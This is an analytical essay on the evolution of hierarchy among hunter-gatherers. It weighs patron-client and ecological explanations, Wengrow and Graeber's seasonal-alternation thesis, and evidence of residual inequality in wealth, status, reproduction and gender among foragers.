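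About 3,260 years ago, foragers at Poverty Point in Louisiana built an earthwork known as Mound A in less than three months. Singh and Glowacki cite an estimate that this took 2,000 labourers and another 1,000 people to support them. The mound shows that foragers could cooperate beyond a single band. It is weak evidence of hierarchy, because a ruler could have ordered the work, but people could also have gathered for a religious purpose, built the mound and gone home.

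### Why rank might follow rich food

Most of these societies lived where food was dense and predictable. That would make people settle down, since a family gains little by leaving a river full of fish. The link to inequality is less obvious, and Singh and Glowacki give three possible reasons for it.

One explanation is coordination. A camp of 30 people contains 435 pairs who might quarrel, and a village of 300 contains 44,850. Reaching consensus becomes slow, and a leader who settles disputes may be worth having despite the burden he imposes. *Playing the political game* presents a mathematical model in which larger groups find it harder to negotiate their own rules, and hierarchy evolves because it reduces that difficulty. The same reasoning applies to work. Crews who hunted whales in northern Alaska and Indonesia needed a captain, and in a model by Paul Hooper and colleagues, everyone gains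 under some conditions by paying a manager to organise the work and punish shirkers. But a quarrelsome village can also split in two, so coordination should produce lasting leaders only where the people who would leave have nowhere good to go, or where a smaller group would be vulnerable to attack.

The second reason is war. Rich places are worth fighting over, and a group under firm leadership may fight better. On the North American Plains, military societies kept order during raids and buffalo hunts. But a good warrior's reputation does not pass to his heirs, and Smith and colleagues have the impression that most war leaders in small-scale societies earn the position by achievement. War can therefore explain why people follow someone in a crisis, but it is a weaker explanation for why they later obey his son.

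The Northwest Coast fits neither explanation well. Its groups were smaller on average than those of Native California, where there was far less inequality. Raiding was common, but chiefs did not have to lead raids, and famous warriors seldom gained rank through their fame.

That leaves control of resources. A family that holds the only good fishing site on a river, because it arrived first or has better weapons and boats, can let others fish in return for labour, tribute or support in a fight. Anthropologists call the family "patrons" and the people it admits "clients".

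### How much a patron can take

The clients' best alternative limits what a patron can demand. Suppose a client family can dry 100 baskets of fish in a season at the patron's site. On the best unclaimed stretch of river it could dry 60, but it would lose the equivalent of 10 by moving there. The family is better off staying as long as it keeps more than 50 baskets, so the patron can take almost 50. In general, if a family produces *y* where it is, would get *w* elsewhere and would lose *c* by moving, a patron can take at most *y − w + c*.

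So plenty of food does not by itself make anyone powerful. If every stretch of river yields 100 baskets and much of the river is unclaimed, the patron can take no more than 10, the amount a worker would lose by moving. To gain power, he needs a site much better than the alternatives. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli therefore expect lasting inequality where good patches are few, easy to defend and much better than the rest. Where good patches are scattered, each family may own one, and nobody has to work for anyone else.

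Competition between patrons also protects clients. If the chief of the next river has an equally good site and asks for only 30 baskets, the family could keep 70 by moving there, so its own chief can take no more than 40. Commoners on the Northwest Coast were in roughly this position. Slaves could not leave, so their owners could take everything beyond what the slaves needed to survive. This logic therefore explains the odd mixture of weak chiefs and total power over slaves better than coordination or war does.

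Clients can also fight back. Singh and Glowacki note that a patron must not take so much that his subordinates would do better by leaving or contesting his position. Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy fits this scheme, because followers who can depose or kill an overbearing man at little risk have an excellent alternative to giving him what he demands. A patron who wants to take more has to make rebellion more dangerous, usually by sharing what he takes with enough armed relatives.

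Inequality lasts only if patrons can also hand down their advantage. *The economics of early inequality* describes a theory in which luck makes some households richer and inheritance then preserves the difference. A study of 21 societies by Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues summarise, found that parents pass on material wealth more reliably than strength, skill or social ties. Foragers generally depend more on strength, skill and social ties, but a chief who controls a river can leave it to his heir.

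Lee, Woodburn and Marlowe use nearly the same reasoning to explain why nobody rules the Hadza or the !Kung. One rule then explains both the Tlingit and the Hadza, and anyone who accepts the exit argument need not treat chiefs and slaves among foragers as anomalies. But if the argument is right, Pleistocene politics depended on how many people lived beside something their neighbours badly needed and could not get elsewhere.

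### A test on the Pacific coast

The Pacific coast of North America is a good place to compare these explanations, because its foragers ranged from near-equals to slave owners. In *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, Smith and Codding (2021) used environmental and social data on 89 of these societies and scored each from 0 to 3, with one point each for ranking within kin groups, unequal distribution of food, and slavery. They also measured how much each society relied on aquatic animals, mainly fish, rather than land plants and animals.

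Their statistical models allowed for shared ancestry and borrowing between neighbours, which might otherwise make one case look like several independent ones. Inequality was higher where people relied on salmon and similar clumped resources and where particular groups owned them. Population pressure, group size and conflict had little or no association with inequality. In a later review, *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, Smith and Codding (2026) compared six explanations, including food surplus and storage. They found robust support for only one, which was that part of the group controlled dense, predictable and clumped resources.

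These results favour the patron-client account over its rivals, but perhaps by less than they seem to. Ownership of fishing sites is one of the predictors and unequal distribution of food is part of the outcome, and we would expect food to be unequally distributed where one family owns the fish. The link with salmon is more informative, since people do not choose where the fish run. All 89 societies also come from one coast and roughly one period, so the results cannot establish that war or coordination failed to create hierarchy elsewhere. War and coordination may both have mattered among the Calusa, who had dozens of villages under one ruler.

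Wengrow and Graeber object to explaining these societies by their food. They think Californians and Northwest Coast peoples defined themselves against each other, a process the anthropologist Gregory Bateson named schismogenesis. Northwest Coast nobles held competitive feasts at which they ate rich food to excess and destroyed heirlooms, while the Yurok and Hupa of north-western California admired hard work and modest eating. Wengrow and Graeber retell a story from the Chetco of the Oregon coast as evidence that people thought about slavery and rejected it. In the story, invaders enslave a gentle and skilful people called the Wogies and grow fat and lazy on their work, until the Wogies slip away one night after a feast.

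A single story written down by an outsider in the nineteenth century is weak evidence. The comparison between the northern societies and the Yurok and Hupa is harder to dismiss, because the Yurok and Hupa also lived on good salmon rivers but never developed slavery on the northern scale. Salmon may have made slavery profitable without making it inevitable. If so, Smith and Codding have identified where hierarchy is likely, and people's ideas about how to live help explain why it didn't appear in some of those places.

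### The diverse histories model

Singh and Glowacki extend this reasoning to the Ice Age. Recent foragers in rich, predictable places have often settled in large groups and become unequal. Middle Stone Age sites on the African coast show that people much like us used such places during the Late Pleistocene. Singh and Glowacki argue that some of those people probably formed large, settled and stratified communities too. Under their diverse histories model, some Late Pleistocene foragers may also have managed wild plants and animals and worked on projects involving hundreds of people. They and their opponents agree that farming later reduced the variety of forager societies, but disagree about how much variety existed before then.

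The model is modest and likely to be true if it is only a claim about what sometimes happened. A few Pleistocene villages with chiefs would confirm it, but they would do little to challenge the claim that *most* people lived as equals. Singh and Glowacki therefore need an argument about population numbers, and they offer a hypothetical one. In their example, a region has 500 patches of equal size. People in 499 of them live at the density of the !Kung, which is 10 to 16 people per 100 square kilometres. People in the remaining patch live at the highest density known among New Guinean foragers, which is 2,500 per 100 square kilometres. If each patch covers 100 square kilometres, the 499 sparse patches hold between 4,990 and 7,984 people, and the dense one holds 2,500. The dense patch therefore has about 24 to 33 per cent of the people on 0.2 per cent of the land.

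This is a useful corrective to counting societies on a map. A survey that sampled one community from each patch would find bands in 499 of every 500 patches and miss a quarter or more of the population. But the result depends heavily on the density of 2,500. At a density of 250, still at least 15 times that of the !Kung, the dense patch holds only about 3 to 5 per cent of the people. Keeping the density at 2,500 but making such patches ten times rarer has the same effect.

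The example thus assumes that Pleistocene people reached the highest densities of any recent foragers in about one place in 500. Those New Guineans lived largely on sago, a palm with a starchy trunk, and on fish. Few Pleistocene shores can have offered anything comparable, and Pleistocene people lacked some of the boats, nets and storage methods that helped later foragers live off the coast. The example also assumes that nobody in the dense patch lived in an egalitarian society, although half of the settled cases in Singh and Glowacki's table have no mark for inequality. If that proportion roughly holds for the Pleistocene, the share of people in unequal societies falls to between 12 and 17 per cent at the original density and about 2 per cent at the lower one.

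This doesn't prove that the true share was small. Rich patches may have been more common than one in 500, and nobody has a reliable census of the Pleistocene. But some of the researchers who have done most to explain forager hierarchy think it became common late. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, for example, describes institutionalised inequality as rare in the archaeological record before the Holocene, but allows that earlier episodes may have begun and ended without being detected.

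### Dominance-seeking and loyalty to strangers

Singh and Glowacki also argue from psychology, noting that people everywhere look for chances to dominate others and quickly recognise who is dominant. If our ancestors had lived for thousands of generations in bands that punished bullies, these tendencies would mostly have harmed the people who had them, and selection should have weakened them. The tendencies make more sense if some ancestors lived where a person could seize resources and use them to coerce others. Selection would then have favoured people who sought dominance when it benefited them and held back when it did not.

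Boehm also expects dominance-seeking to persist, since in his theory levelling only keeps it in check. Singh and Glowacki cite his 1993 paper as evidence that foragers still try to dominate others. Because both theories predict this motive, evidence of it doesn't support one over the other.

Their argument is stronger against the idea that executions bred aggression out of our species. The more strongly Wrangham or Boehm believes that levelling changed inherited motives, the more he has to explain why so much of the urge to dominate survived. Wrangham can answer that selection acted against hot temper but not calculated ambition. Boehm can answer with his suggestion that the urge to dominate and the resentment of being dominated come from much the same disposition. If so, a man without any of it would be easy to exploit, and selection could not remove the urge without also removing the resistance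 that keeps a band equal.

The other psychological argument is about loyalty to large groups. In experiments, people favour strangers who share nothing with them except a shirt colour or a taste in paintings. Singh and Glowacki find this puzzling if our ancestors cooperated only with a few dozen familiar people, but reasonable if some lived in villages of a thousand. Their own evidence suggests a simpler explanation, because mobile foragers also meet strangers. The Arrernte of central Australia, who numbered about 2,000, gathered from across their territory for a festival that lasted more than four months. Lee guessed that a !Kung initiation could bring together more than 200 people. Someone who met hundreds of slightly familiar allies at these gatherings would benefit from trusting people who wore the right ornaments or spoke the right dialect, even if nobody had the power to give orders.

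## The case that societies alternated between hierarchy and equality

When an Arrernte festival ended, people went back to their small camps. The archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber argue that in many societies the political order changed with the size of the camp. The same person might be subject to a police force in August and to no authority in December. If Ice Age foragers lived like this, it makes little sense to ask whether they were equal.

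Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, find it puzzling that Boehm credits humans with many more ways of resisting domination than other apes have, yet thinks they used this ability to reach the same egalitarian result for thousands of generations. Wengrow and Graeber also object to archaeologists who treat the rich burials and large buildings of Ice Age Europe as signs of a fixed, ranked society, since this only replaces one unchanging type of forager with another. They propose instead that Pleistocene foragers switched "consciously and deliberately" between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements. Ice Age Europe had sharp seasons and migrating herds, so people had reason to gather and scatter every year, and each gathering gave them a chance to build a political order and then take it apart.

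The puzzle about Boehm is less serious than it looks, because people could have been choosing equality even if the result never changed. People who hate taking orders and can easily walk away from a bully might choose it every time, and Boehm thinks they had to keep working to maintain it.

Graeber and Wengrow also had a political reason for rejecting the usual story that farming ended the equality of early human bands. In *How to change the course of human history* (2018), they object that this story makes inequality look inevitable. Their historical claim became much bolder in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), which holds that humans spent "most of the last 40,000 or so years" moving between forms of social organisation. The historian Walter Scheidel replies in *Resetting History’s Dial?* (2022) that this is "not impossible, but surely impossible to know". The main question of *The Dawn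 of Everything* is how people got stuck with a single form of hierarchy after once moving in and out of several.

### Who obeyed whom, and when

Most of the evidence comes from three works that Wengrow and Graeber think anthropologists have neglected: an essay on the Inuit by Marcel Mauss and Henri Beuchat (1904–5), Claude Lévi-Strauss's study of Nambikwara chiefs (1944), and a lecture on Native American politics by Robert Lowie (1948). The season in which authority was stronger varied from place to place.

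| People | Season of stronger authority | Size of group then | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inuit | Summer | Small | The senior man of a family group |
| Nambikwara (Brazil) | Dry season | Small | The chief of a foraging band |
| Gê and Bororo (Brazil) | Dry season, on trek | Small | Male elders |
| Cheyenne and Lakota | Late summer | Large | Police, alongside tribal chiefs |
| Kwakwaka'wakw (British Columbia) | Winter | Large | Nobles and ceremonial societies |

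Authority was stronger in the larger camps of only two of the five peoples. Wengrow and Graeber conclude that the only pattern is the shifting itself. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the list can't show how common alternation was. It does show that crowding alone doesn't produce authority, and that authority can even weaken as groups grow.

### The Inuit in summer and winter

Mauss and Beuchat worked from other people's reports of the Arctic. In summer, they wrote, Inuit families scattered to fish in fresh water and hunt caribou, each group under a senior man who could coerce his sons. People asserted property rights and sometimes marked their hunting weapons. In winter, families gathered on the coast, where there were seals and walrus, and lived together in large houses. A man now gained prestige by giving things away and could lead only by persuasion.

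The summer authority was mainly that of a father over his household. Boehm claims only that nobody dominated others *outside* the family, so by his definition the Inuit were egalitarian all year, and the essay is not evidence against him. By the minimal definition, in which no adult can command another, they were not egalitarian in summer, because grown sons had to obey their fathers. The Inuit therefore did alternate between hierarchy and equality, but the hierarchy was of a kind that Boehm's definition leaves out.

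### What the Nambikwara did in the dry season

In Lévi-Strauss's account, the Nambikwara of north-western Mato Grosso spent the rainy season gardening in hilltop villages of several hundred people. In the dry season they split into small foraging bands, and a chief's reputation depended on how well he guided his band. If he did well, many people would settle in his village when the rains came. There he was mostly a mediator, though he also directed house-building and gardening.

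According to ArtReview, the 2021 book describes Amazonians who moved between an authoritarian hunting society and a democratic gardening settlement. "Authoritarian" seems much too strong for a chief who needed his followers' approval in both seasons and whose followers could leave to join someone else. The Nambikwara also grew crops, so they are at best an indirect guide to Ice Age foragers.

Later fieldworkers doubted that the Nambikwara moved with the seasons at all. Paul Aspelin, who worked among them about thirty years after Lévi-Strauss, found that much of what they did to get food was the same in the wet and dry months. In *Nambiquara ‘Nomadism’*, Price (1991) restates his and Aspelin's argument that the Nambikwara had fairly permanent villages and an established farming tradition. Price found no reason to think that everyone left to hunt at the same time. An earlier visitor, Carnier,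 had described well-kept gardens in the dry season, which suggests that somebody had stayed behind to tend them.

Lévi-Strauss replied to Aspelin in 1976 that missionaries who had lived with the Nambikwara for ten years confirmed the seasonal moves. He suggested that new airfields and highways might since have changed how people travelled. Wengrow and Graeber report this exchange in a note and still use the Nambikwara as an example.

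Lévi-Strauss and his critics could both have described accurately what they saw. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Allegories Of Wildness ~ The Cartography Of War And Peace* describes how Nambikwara groups under outside pressure had begun hiding their villages and gardens in remote places by the twentieth century. Some may have given up gardening for a time. Lévi-Strauss might therefore have met people who really were wandering, or he might have missed gardens that the Nambikwara had hidden from strangers. In either case, he would have seen a response to invasion rather than an old seasonal custom.

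Price came to respect Lévi-Strauss's observations on leadership, but he explained strong leaders differently. According to the foreword of *Leadership in Lowland South America* (1993), edited by Waud Kracke, he thought that Nambikwara leadership was mainly a matter of kinship and that authoritarian leaders might emerge when a group was in constant danger. In the same volume, Robert Carneiro describes Amazonian chiefs whose wartime powers, including the power of life and death, often far exceeded their powers in peacetime. He also describes the Island Caribs, who recognised no superior in peacetime but elected captains for war. Nobody spoke in the presence of an island chief unless he asked or ordered them to.

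These cases support Wengrow and Graeber's view that people can accept strict authority for a while and then withdraw it, but they weaken the link to seasons, because danger can come at any time of year. In a review for Times Higher Education (2021), the anthropologist Chris Knight calls the alternations in *The Dawn of Everything* "one-sidedly seasonal". Societies also alternate between war and peace.

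### The buffalo police

Lowie's account of the Great Plains is the best evidence for the theory. In late summer, small bands of Cheyenne and Lakota came together to hunt bison and hold rituals such as the Sun Dance. A military club, a clan or a specially chosen group then acted as police. They confiscated meat from anyone who hunted without permission, and in most tribes also whipped him and destroyed his property. If he resisted, they killed him. They could also direct migrations, control festival crowds and stop young men from starting a war at a bad moment. In a murder case, however, they could use only moral persuasion. When the bands separated, the police had no duties until the next gathering.

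During the hunt, this plainly violates the minimal definition of an egalitarian society. Boehm could answer that the police were a reverse dominance hierarchy with appointed officers, because they punished people who put everybody's food at risk. This description fits the hunting rules well but the ban on untimely wars less well, because a chief decided which wars were untimely.

The nature of the hunt explains much about the police, because a hunter who goes ahead alone can scatter the herd for everyone. If each hunter independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing this on a given day, a party of ten will get through the day without a disturbance about 90 per cent of the time, but a party of 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. Friendly pressure may be enough for ten hunters, but 200 probably need something stronger. Lowie connected the police with large gatherings and said that families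 living apart needed no special discipline.

Different clans or warrior societies policed the hunt in different years, so anyone who whipped his neighbours one summer might have to answer to them the next. The hunt itself doesn't explain this rotation, since a permanent force would presumably have protected the herd just as well. People seem to have wanted the police to be strong during the hunt without letting any group hold that power permanently, and this is the clearest sign of deliberate design in any of the five cases.

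The main difficulty is that these societies were recent. Horses spread north from Spanish colonies and reached much of the northern Plains only in the eighteenth century. They let people follow the herds over long distances, carry bigger tents and more food, and gather in larger camps. The Cheyenne had been village farmers further east before they became mounted hunters. People had driven bison over cliffs on foot for thousands of years before horses arrived, however. Those drives needed discipline too, so some kind of hunting police may be much older than mounted hunting. But the police Lowie describes belonged to mounted societies, and Ice Age reindeer hunters had neither their mobility nor mounted enemies.

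### Winter ranks among the Kwakwaka'wakw

Mauss and Beuchat contrasted the Inuit with the Kwakwaka'wakw, whom older books call the Kwakiutl. In winter, the Kwakwaka'wakw gathered in villages where nobles and commoners were organised into a hierarchy of religious societies. People used different names in winter and summer. During the Midwinter Ceremonial, performers called bear dancers and fool dancers had real police powers, which ended with the ritual. In summer, people lived in smaller, less formal clan groups with less coercion.

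The Kwakwaka'wakw still had ranks and slaves in summer, however, so they alternated between more and less hierarchy rather than between hierarchy and equality. Winter may not even have been the more unequal season in practice, because the leading families' control of fishing sites mattered most in the warmer months, when the salmon ran. Winter may have been mainly the season for displaying rank.

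### Choosing a political order, or adapting to one

Wengrow and Graeber's argument also depends on the claim that people understood what they were doing when they alternated, and used this understanding to experiment. The Kwakwaka'wakw names and the rotation of the Plains police are strong evidence that people noticed the difference between seasons.

This awareness helps answer an old objection to the French anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who argued in *La Société contre l'État* (1974) that Amazonian peoples deliberately organised themselves to prevent coercive power. Critics asked how they could guard against something they had never experienced. Wengrow and Graeber reply that many of them had experienced a version of it, since the Gê and Bororo lived under the authority of elders whenever their villages broke up to go trekking. The same reply would help Boehm, whose foragers also resist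 a ruler before one has appeared. It is more convincing for the Plains, where people had seen a man whipped, than for Brazil, where the leader of a trek was an older relative.

But people can understand a change without having chosen it. A shepherd knows he will work nights in the lambing season, but he doesn't decide when the lambs come. Scheidel complains that Graeber and Wengrow don't examine how far seasonal flexibility depended on particular ecological conditions, and he is right that ecology could explain much of it. Bison hunts go better with discipline. Seal hunters' catches vary from day to day, so generosity in the winter house makes sense for the same reason as the meat pooling that Boehm describes.

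Wengrow and Graeber partly anticipated this objection in 2015. They wrote that sharp seasons gave people opportunities to rethink their social arrangements, rather than changing their social abilities. Ecological explanations are also easy to invent afterwards. If the Inuit had obeyed strict headmen in winter, someone could have argued that crowded houses need firm leadership. A fair test would compare neighbours with the same seasons and food. Comparing the Yurok and Hupa with the salmon fishers further north comes close to such a test, and it suggests that people who rely on similar food still have some choice in how they organise their societies.

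In *Wrong About (Almost) Everything*, Knight attacks the idea of choice more directly. He takes Graeber and Wengrow to mean that people who have been free and equal for a while will choose oppression just to make a change, which he finds "hardly credible". He prefers the standard view that an egalitarian past shaped human political instincts. His summary is unfair to the Plains case, where people accepted police because they had a bison hunt to organise. But a theory of free choice does need to explain why anyone would choose to live under people who could whip them, and the need to organise the hunt is the best available explanation.

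The same cases can also support a gloomier conclusion. A sympathetic review in Chicago Review reads the book as mainly about how domination makes rigid what people had freely created. Scheidel thinks that if foragers who could easily leave were already willing to submit for part of the year, they were better prepared for permanent hierarchy than Graeber and Wengrow would like. He also argues that seasonal switching suggests only that the change from bands to states was gradual, and doesn't refute the idea that it happened.

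Carneiro describes one way temporary authority could become permanent. A chief who collects food and hands it all out gains affection but no power. His power grows when he keeps most of the food for himself and his supporters, but people tolerate this only if he already has power from another source. Carneiro thinks that in Amazonia this source was frequent and successful war. A village's war leader goes back to being a neighbour after a two-month war, but he may never have to if the war never really ends. This would be a fairly simple explanation of how people got stuck in hierarchy, although Carneiro's evidence comes mostly from gardeners rather than foragers.

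### Whether seasonal politics leaves traces

If Wengrow and Graeber are right, the same people should have had different politics in their summer and winter camps, and should have dismantled the stricter order every year. Boehm instead expects mobile foragers to have been equals in every season, while Singh and Glowacki expect politics to have varied mainly from place to place.

Archaeologists can often tell in which season people used a site, because growth marks in the teeth and antlers of their prey show when the animals died. In south-western France, Randall White found that the larger late Ice Age sites lay close to fords and river bends, where hunters could intercept migrating reindeer. He proposed that people gathered there in winter and dispersed in summer. On the Central Russian Plain, Olga Soffer found riverside settlements with mammoth-bone houses, storage and imported amber, as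 well as plainer sites on higher ground. She interpreted the riverside settlements as the cold-weather camps and the plainer sites as the warm-weather camps of one population.

Some regions fit this pattern less well. Large groups seem to have met between early autumn and spring in the Pavlov Hills of Moravia, in the Czech Republic, but there was enough food nearby for some people to have stayed all year. Recent work on animal remains has found that hunting seasons and kinds of movement varied across Europe. Wengrow and Graeber accept this, and their theory doesn't require everyone to have followed the same calendar.

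The theory requires politics to have changed with the seasons, and evidence that people gathered can't establish that. Inuit winter settlements and Lakota summer camps both brought together people who lived apart for the rest of the year, but the Inuit had less coercion when they gathered and the Lakota had more. This variety makes the theory hard to reduce to ecology but also very hard to test, because an archaeologist who finds a big winter camp from 20,000 years ago can't tell from its size whether it resembled the Inuit settlements or the Lakota camps.

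Wengrow and Graeber do offer one example of dismantling, from Göbekli Tepe in south-eastern Turkey, where foragers put up stone enclosures around 9000 BC. They interpret the fill inside the enclosures as the remains of great feasts, which people used to bury the buildings quickly and deliberately. The site's excavators have since attributed much of the fill to rubble that slid down the slopes. Even a deliberate burial would be weak evidence for seasonal politics, because the enclosures date from the Holocene and filling in a building once, possibly after many years of use, is not an annual cycle. Nor would it show that people had given up hierarchy.

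Human teeth might provide a better test, because they form in layers during childhood and the chemistry of those layers can record changes in diet. If some children in a group ate much better than others, but only in the months when everyone gathered, that would suggest a seasonal hierarchy in access to food. A permanent aristocracy should leave differences throughout the year, and a society of equals should leave few at any time. Such a study would still miss any authority that didn't affect what children ate, including most of what the Plains police did.

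Even if alternation was common, the question of original equality still makes sense, because one can ask how much of their lives people spent under someone else's command. If half of all Late Pleistocene people alternated and the stricter season lasted three months, people would have spent an average of one-eighth of their time under coercive authority. If everyone alternated and the stricter season lasted six months, they would have spent half. The first result would fit Boehm's account far better than the second, but archaeologists cannot yet say which is closer to the truth.

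## The case that egalitarian societies are still unequal

People who take orders from no one at any time of year can still be unequal in other ways. One Hadza man may be a famous hunter with many relatives in camp, while his neighbour has poor eyesight and no allies. In a review published online in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in November 2025, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden found inequality in seven connected areas among peoples whom anthropologists call egalitarian: embodied capital (strength, health and skill), social capital (kin, allies and reputation), leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and reproduction.

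In a passage quoted in The Debrief's *New Study Debunks the Myth of Truly “Egalitarian” Societies in Human History*, the study describes inequality among many foragers and gardeners as "strikingly low" next to that of herders, farmers and industrial states. It mainly disputes the belief, common outside anthropology, that these peoples are equal in wealth and rank because they value fairness. Boehm, who distinguished egalitarianism from actual equality, never believed this. Inequalities therefore count against his view only if they give one adult power over another.

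### Skill, allies and influence

Hunting skill brings some rewards even among the Hadza. According to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives. The effect of such skill on the number of children people have is less clear among the Hadza and the Batek than in many other small societies. Among the Batek, neither how much food people brought in nor how readily they shared it predicted their lifetime number of children well.

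Physical weakness can matter more than lack of skill. The Debrief mentions that some of these societies used to abandon infirm or disabled people. This fits awkwardly with the minimal definition of egalitarianism, because a camp that leaves a sick man behind denies him a living, even though nobody gives him orders.

Social capital is harder to measure than strength. *Competition for Cooperation* reports a game among the BaYaka, foragers of the Congo Basin, in which people chose who should receive sticks of honey. Some people were chosen much more often than others, and these popular people had more campmates to feed them when food was short, better health and higher fertility. Popularity also seemed to run in families. The correlation between fathers and their adult children was 0.65, but this came from only 14 pairs. Treated as an ordinary correlation, it has a 95 per cent confidence interval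 of about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation with mothers was 0.17 in 26 pairs, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish that fathers matter more.

Leadership bears most directly on Boehm's argument. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden find that some people have more influence than others over group decisions even in the most egalitarian societies, although leaders' positions there are less formal, coercive or profitable. In a broader comparison, *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies* (2020), Zachary Garfield, Kristen Syme and Edward Hagen coded 1,212 ethnographic passages on leadership from 59 mostly non-industrial societies, 13 of them foragers. Ethnographers commonly described leaders as knowledgeable people who settled conflicts and gained material or social benefits from their position.

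Those benefits make leaders look less selfless than Woodburn's modest hunters, but a leader can profit from his position without being able to coerce anyone. Thirteen societies are also too few to show how common coercive leaders are among foragers. Even if a random sample of 13 contained none, the true share could be as high as 20 per cent.

### What foragers own and inherit

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A camp in which half the households own three times as much as the other half has a Gini of 0.25.

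*Wealth Transmission and Inequality Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Smith, Hill and colleagues, 2010) estimated inequality in five populations: the Ache of Paraguay, the Hadza, the Ju/'hoansi, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, and the Meriam of the Torres Strait. It counted as wealth anything that contributes to a person's well-being, including body weight, hunting success, household goods and exchange partners. The average Gini coefficient, weighted by the importance of each kind of wealth, was about 0.25. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* gives 0.42 for a sample of herding societies, a figure taken from *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues, 2009).

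The same five populations had an average parent–child coefficient of about 0.19, which means that parents with 10 per cent more wealth tend to have children with about 2 per cent more. Eric Smith and colleagues call this low to moderate. Even so, if wealth follows a bell curve and the coefficient is treated as a correlation, a child of parents in the richest tenth has about a 17 per cent chance of ending up there, compared with about 5 per cent for a child of parents in the poorest tenth.

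These averages are a poor guide to mobile bands. The Meriam and the people of Lamalera live in settled villages, and Lamalera families own shares in whaling boats, which Woodburn would count as delayed-return property. The averages also combine body weight with possessions such as beads, which vary far more. One person can easily own ten times as many beads as another, but weight can't differ that much between healthy adults.

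The Agta of the Philippines are a better test because many of them still move camp. *Wealth, health and inequality in Agta foragers* gives an average wealth Gini of 0.23, with values up to 0.44. It is fairer to compare that average with wealth Ginis in the most equal industrial countries, such as 0.64 in the Netherlands and 0.71 in Denmark, than with their income Ginis, which are between 0.25 and 0.29. Still, 0.44 is large. If a camp had only two levels of wealth, with half the people at each, a Gini of 0.44 would mean that the richer half owned about sixteen times as much as the poorer half.

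Among the Agta, parents' wealth did not clearly predict their adult children's wealth. But the confidence interval for men ran from −0.64 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to strong inheritance.

Differences in possessions among the Agta also seem to have had little effect on health. Of a range of measures, only red blood cell count was strongly related to wealth inequality. Among the Hadza, a man's status did not predict his stress. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that inequality is less dangerous when an advantage in one part of life can't be turned into advantages elsewhere. The Agta and Hadza results fit that description fairly well, but the BaYaka results fit it less well because popularity there brought food, health and children.

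Livestock helps to explain why herders are more unequal. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* points out that animals last, pass easily to heirs and, unlike a hunter's arrows, multiply, so a family with a large herd can get richer faster than one with a small herd. Land is a more serious exception to egalitarianism. The Debrief reports that some nominally egalitarian societies recognise exclusive rights to land, trees or stretches of coast, while others have real but flexible boundaries. These rights probably do little harm if owners routinely let visitors in, but if owners can refuse, the society may be closer to the salmon fishers of the Northwest Coast than the word "egalitarian" suggests.

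### Status and the number of children

A man's status can also affect how many descendants he leaves. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi 2016) combined 288 results and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between the two. The effect is modest, accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation among men. Surprisingly, it did not differ significantly between foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. Eric Alden Smith, in *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, points out a noticeable difference between strictly monogamous societies and the rest.

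This weakens one part of Boehm's evolutionary argument. He thought levelling made rank nearly irrelevant to reproduction, but high-status foragers apparently have more children, much as high-status farmers do. The lack of a significant difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the effects are equal, and the Hadza and Batek evidence suggests the effect may be weaker in the most egalitarian bands. Boehm could also reply that it matters how men gain their status. If foragers admire generous hunters and shun bullies, selection can favour status and still work against bullying.

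*Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, popularity in gift games predicted which men had more than one wife. However, polygyny is not common among foragers. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* classifies 10 of 25 foraging populations as monogamous by custom and 13 as tolerating rare polygyny. Only 2 treated polygyny as normal, compared with 8 of 16 herding populations.

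Across 90 populations, inequality in reproduction varied little with how people made their living. This makes it a poor measure of political equality, because foragers and farmers may have similar levels for different reasons. Foragers have little property to support several wives, while many farming societies have great differences in wealth but require monogamy. Men in some foraging groups also stop having children fairly early. *Variation in Male Reproductive Longevity across Traditional Societies* (Vinicius, Mace and Migliano 2014) found this among the !Kung, Hadza and Agta, whereas Gambian farmers and Turkana herders had more polygyny and more children late in life.

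### Women and men

Woodburn and Boehm mostly left relations between the sexes out of their claims, but Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden include them. They accept that women in many foraging societies have considerable freedom over where they go, whom they marry and how they get food. They also find differences between men and women in work, ritual authority, control of knowledge and exposure to violence.

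In a 1982 chapter, *Politics, Sexual and Nonsexual, in an Egalitarian Society*, Lee estimated that !Kung men did about two-thirds of the talking in discussions between the sexes, and he observed that men more often spoke for the group. Consensus protects people poorly if they seldom speak, although talking more does not necessarily mean that men got their way.

Observers can also overlook women's influence. *Status does not predict stress* describes how Hadza women forage together and have their own places in camp to work and talk. In some societies, women may have their own hierarchy. An anthropologist who ranks everyone by their standing among the men would then misjudge the women's status.

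The best evidence for equality between the sexes comes from decisions about where to live. In *Sex equality can explain the unique social structure of hunter-gatherer bands* (2015), Mark Dyble and colleagues used a computer model to explain why many people in foraging camps are unrelated even though people like to live with relatives. In the model, when only one sex chooses where to live, camps fill up with that sex's kin. When husbands and wives have an equal say, each couple moves between his relatives and hers, and the camp ends up with fewer close relatives.

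For example, four brothers who live together with their wives make a camp of eight adults, and six of the 28 possible pairs are brothers. If instead each new couple joins because the husband is the brother of the last wife to arrive, the camp still has eight adults but only three pairs of siblings. The gap widens as the camp grows. Dyble and colleagues found that the equal-say version of their model closely matched actual camps of Agta and BaYaka. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* adds that the Agta resemble the Ache, Hadza and Ju/'hoansi in camp size, residence and relatedness, so the pattern is probably not a local accident.

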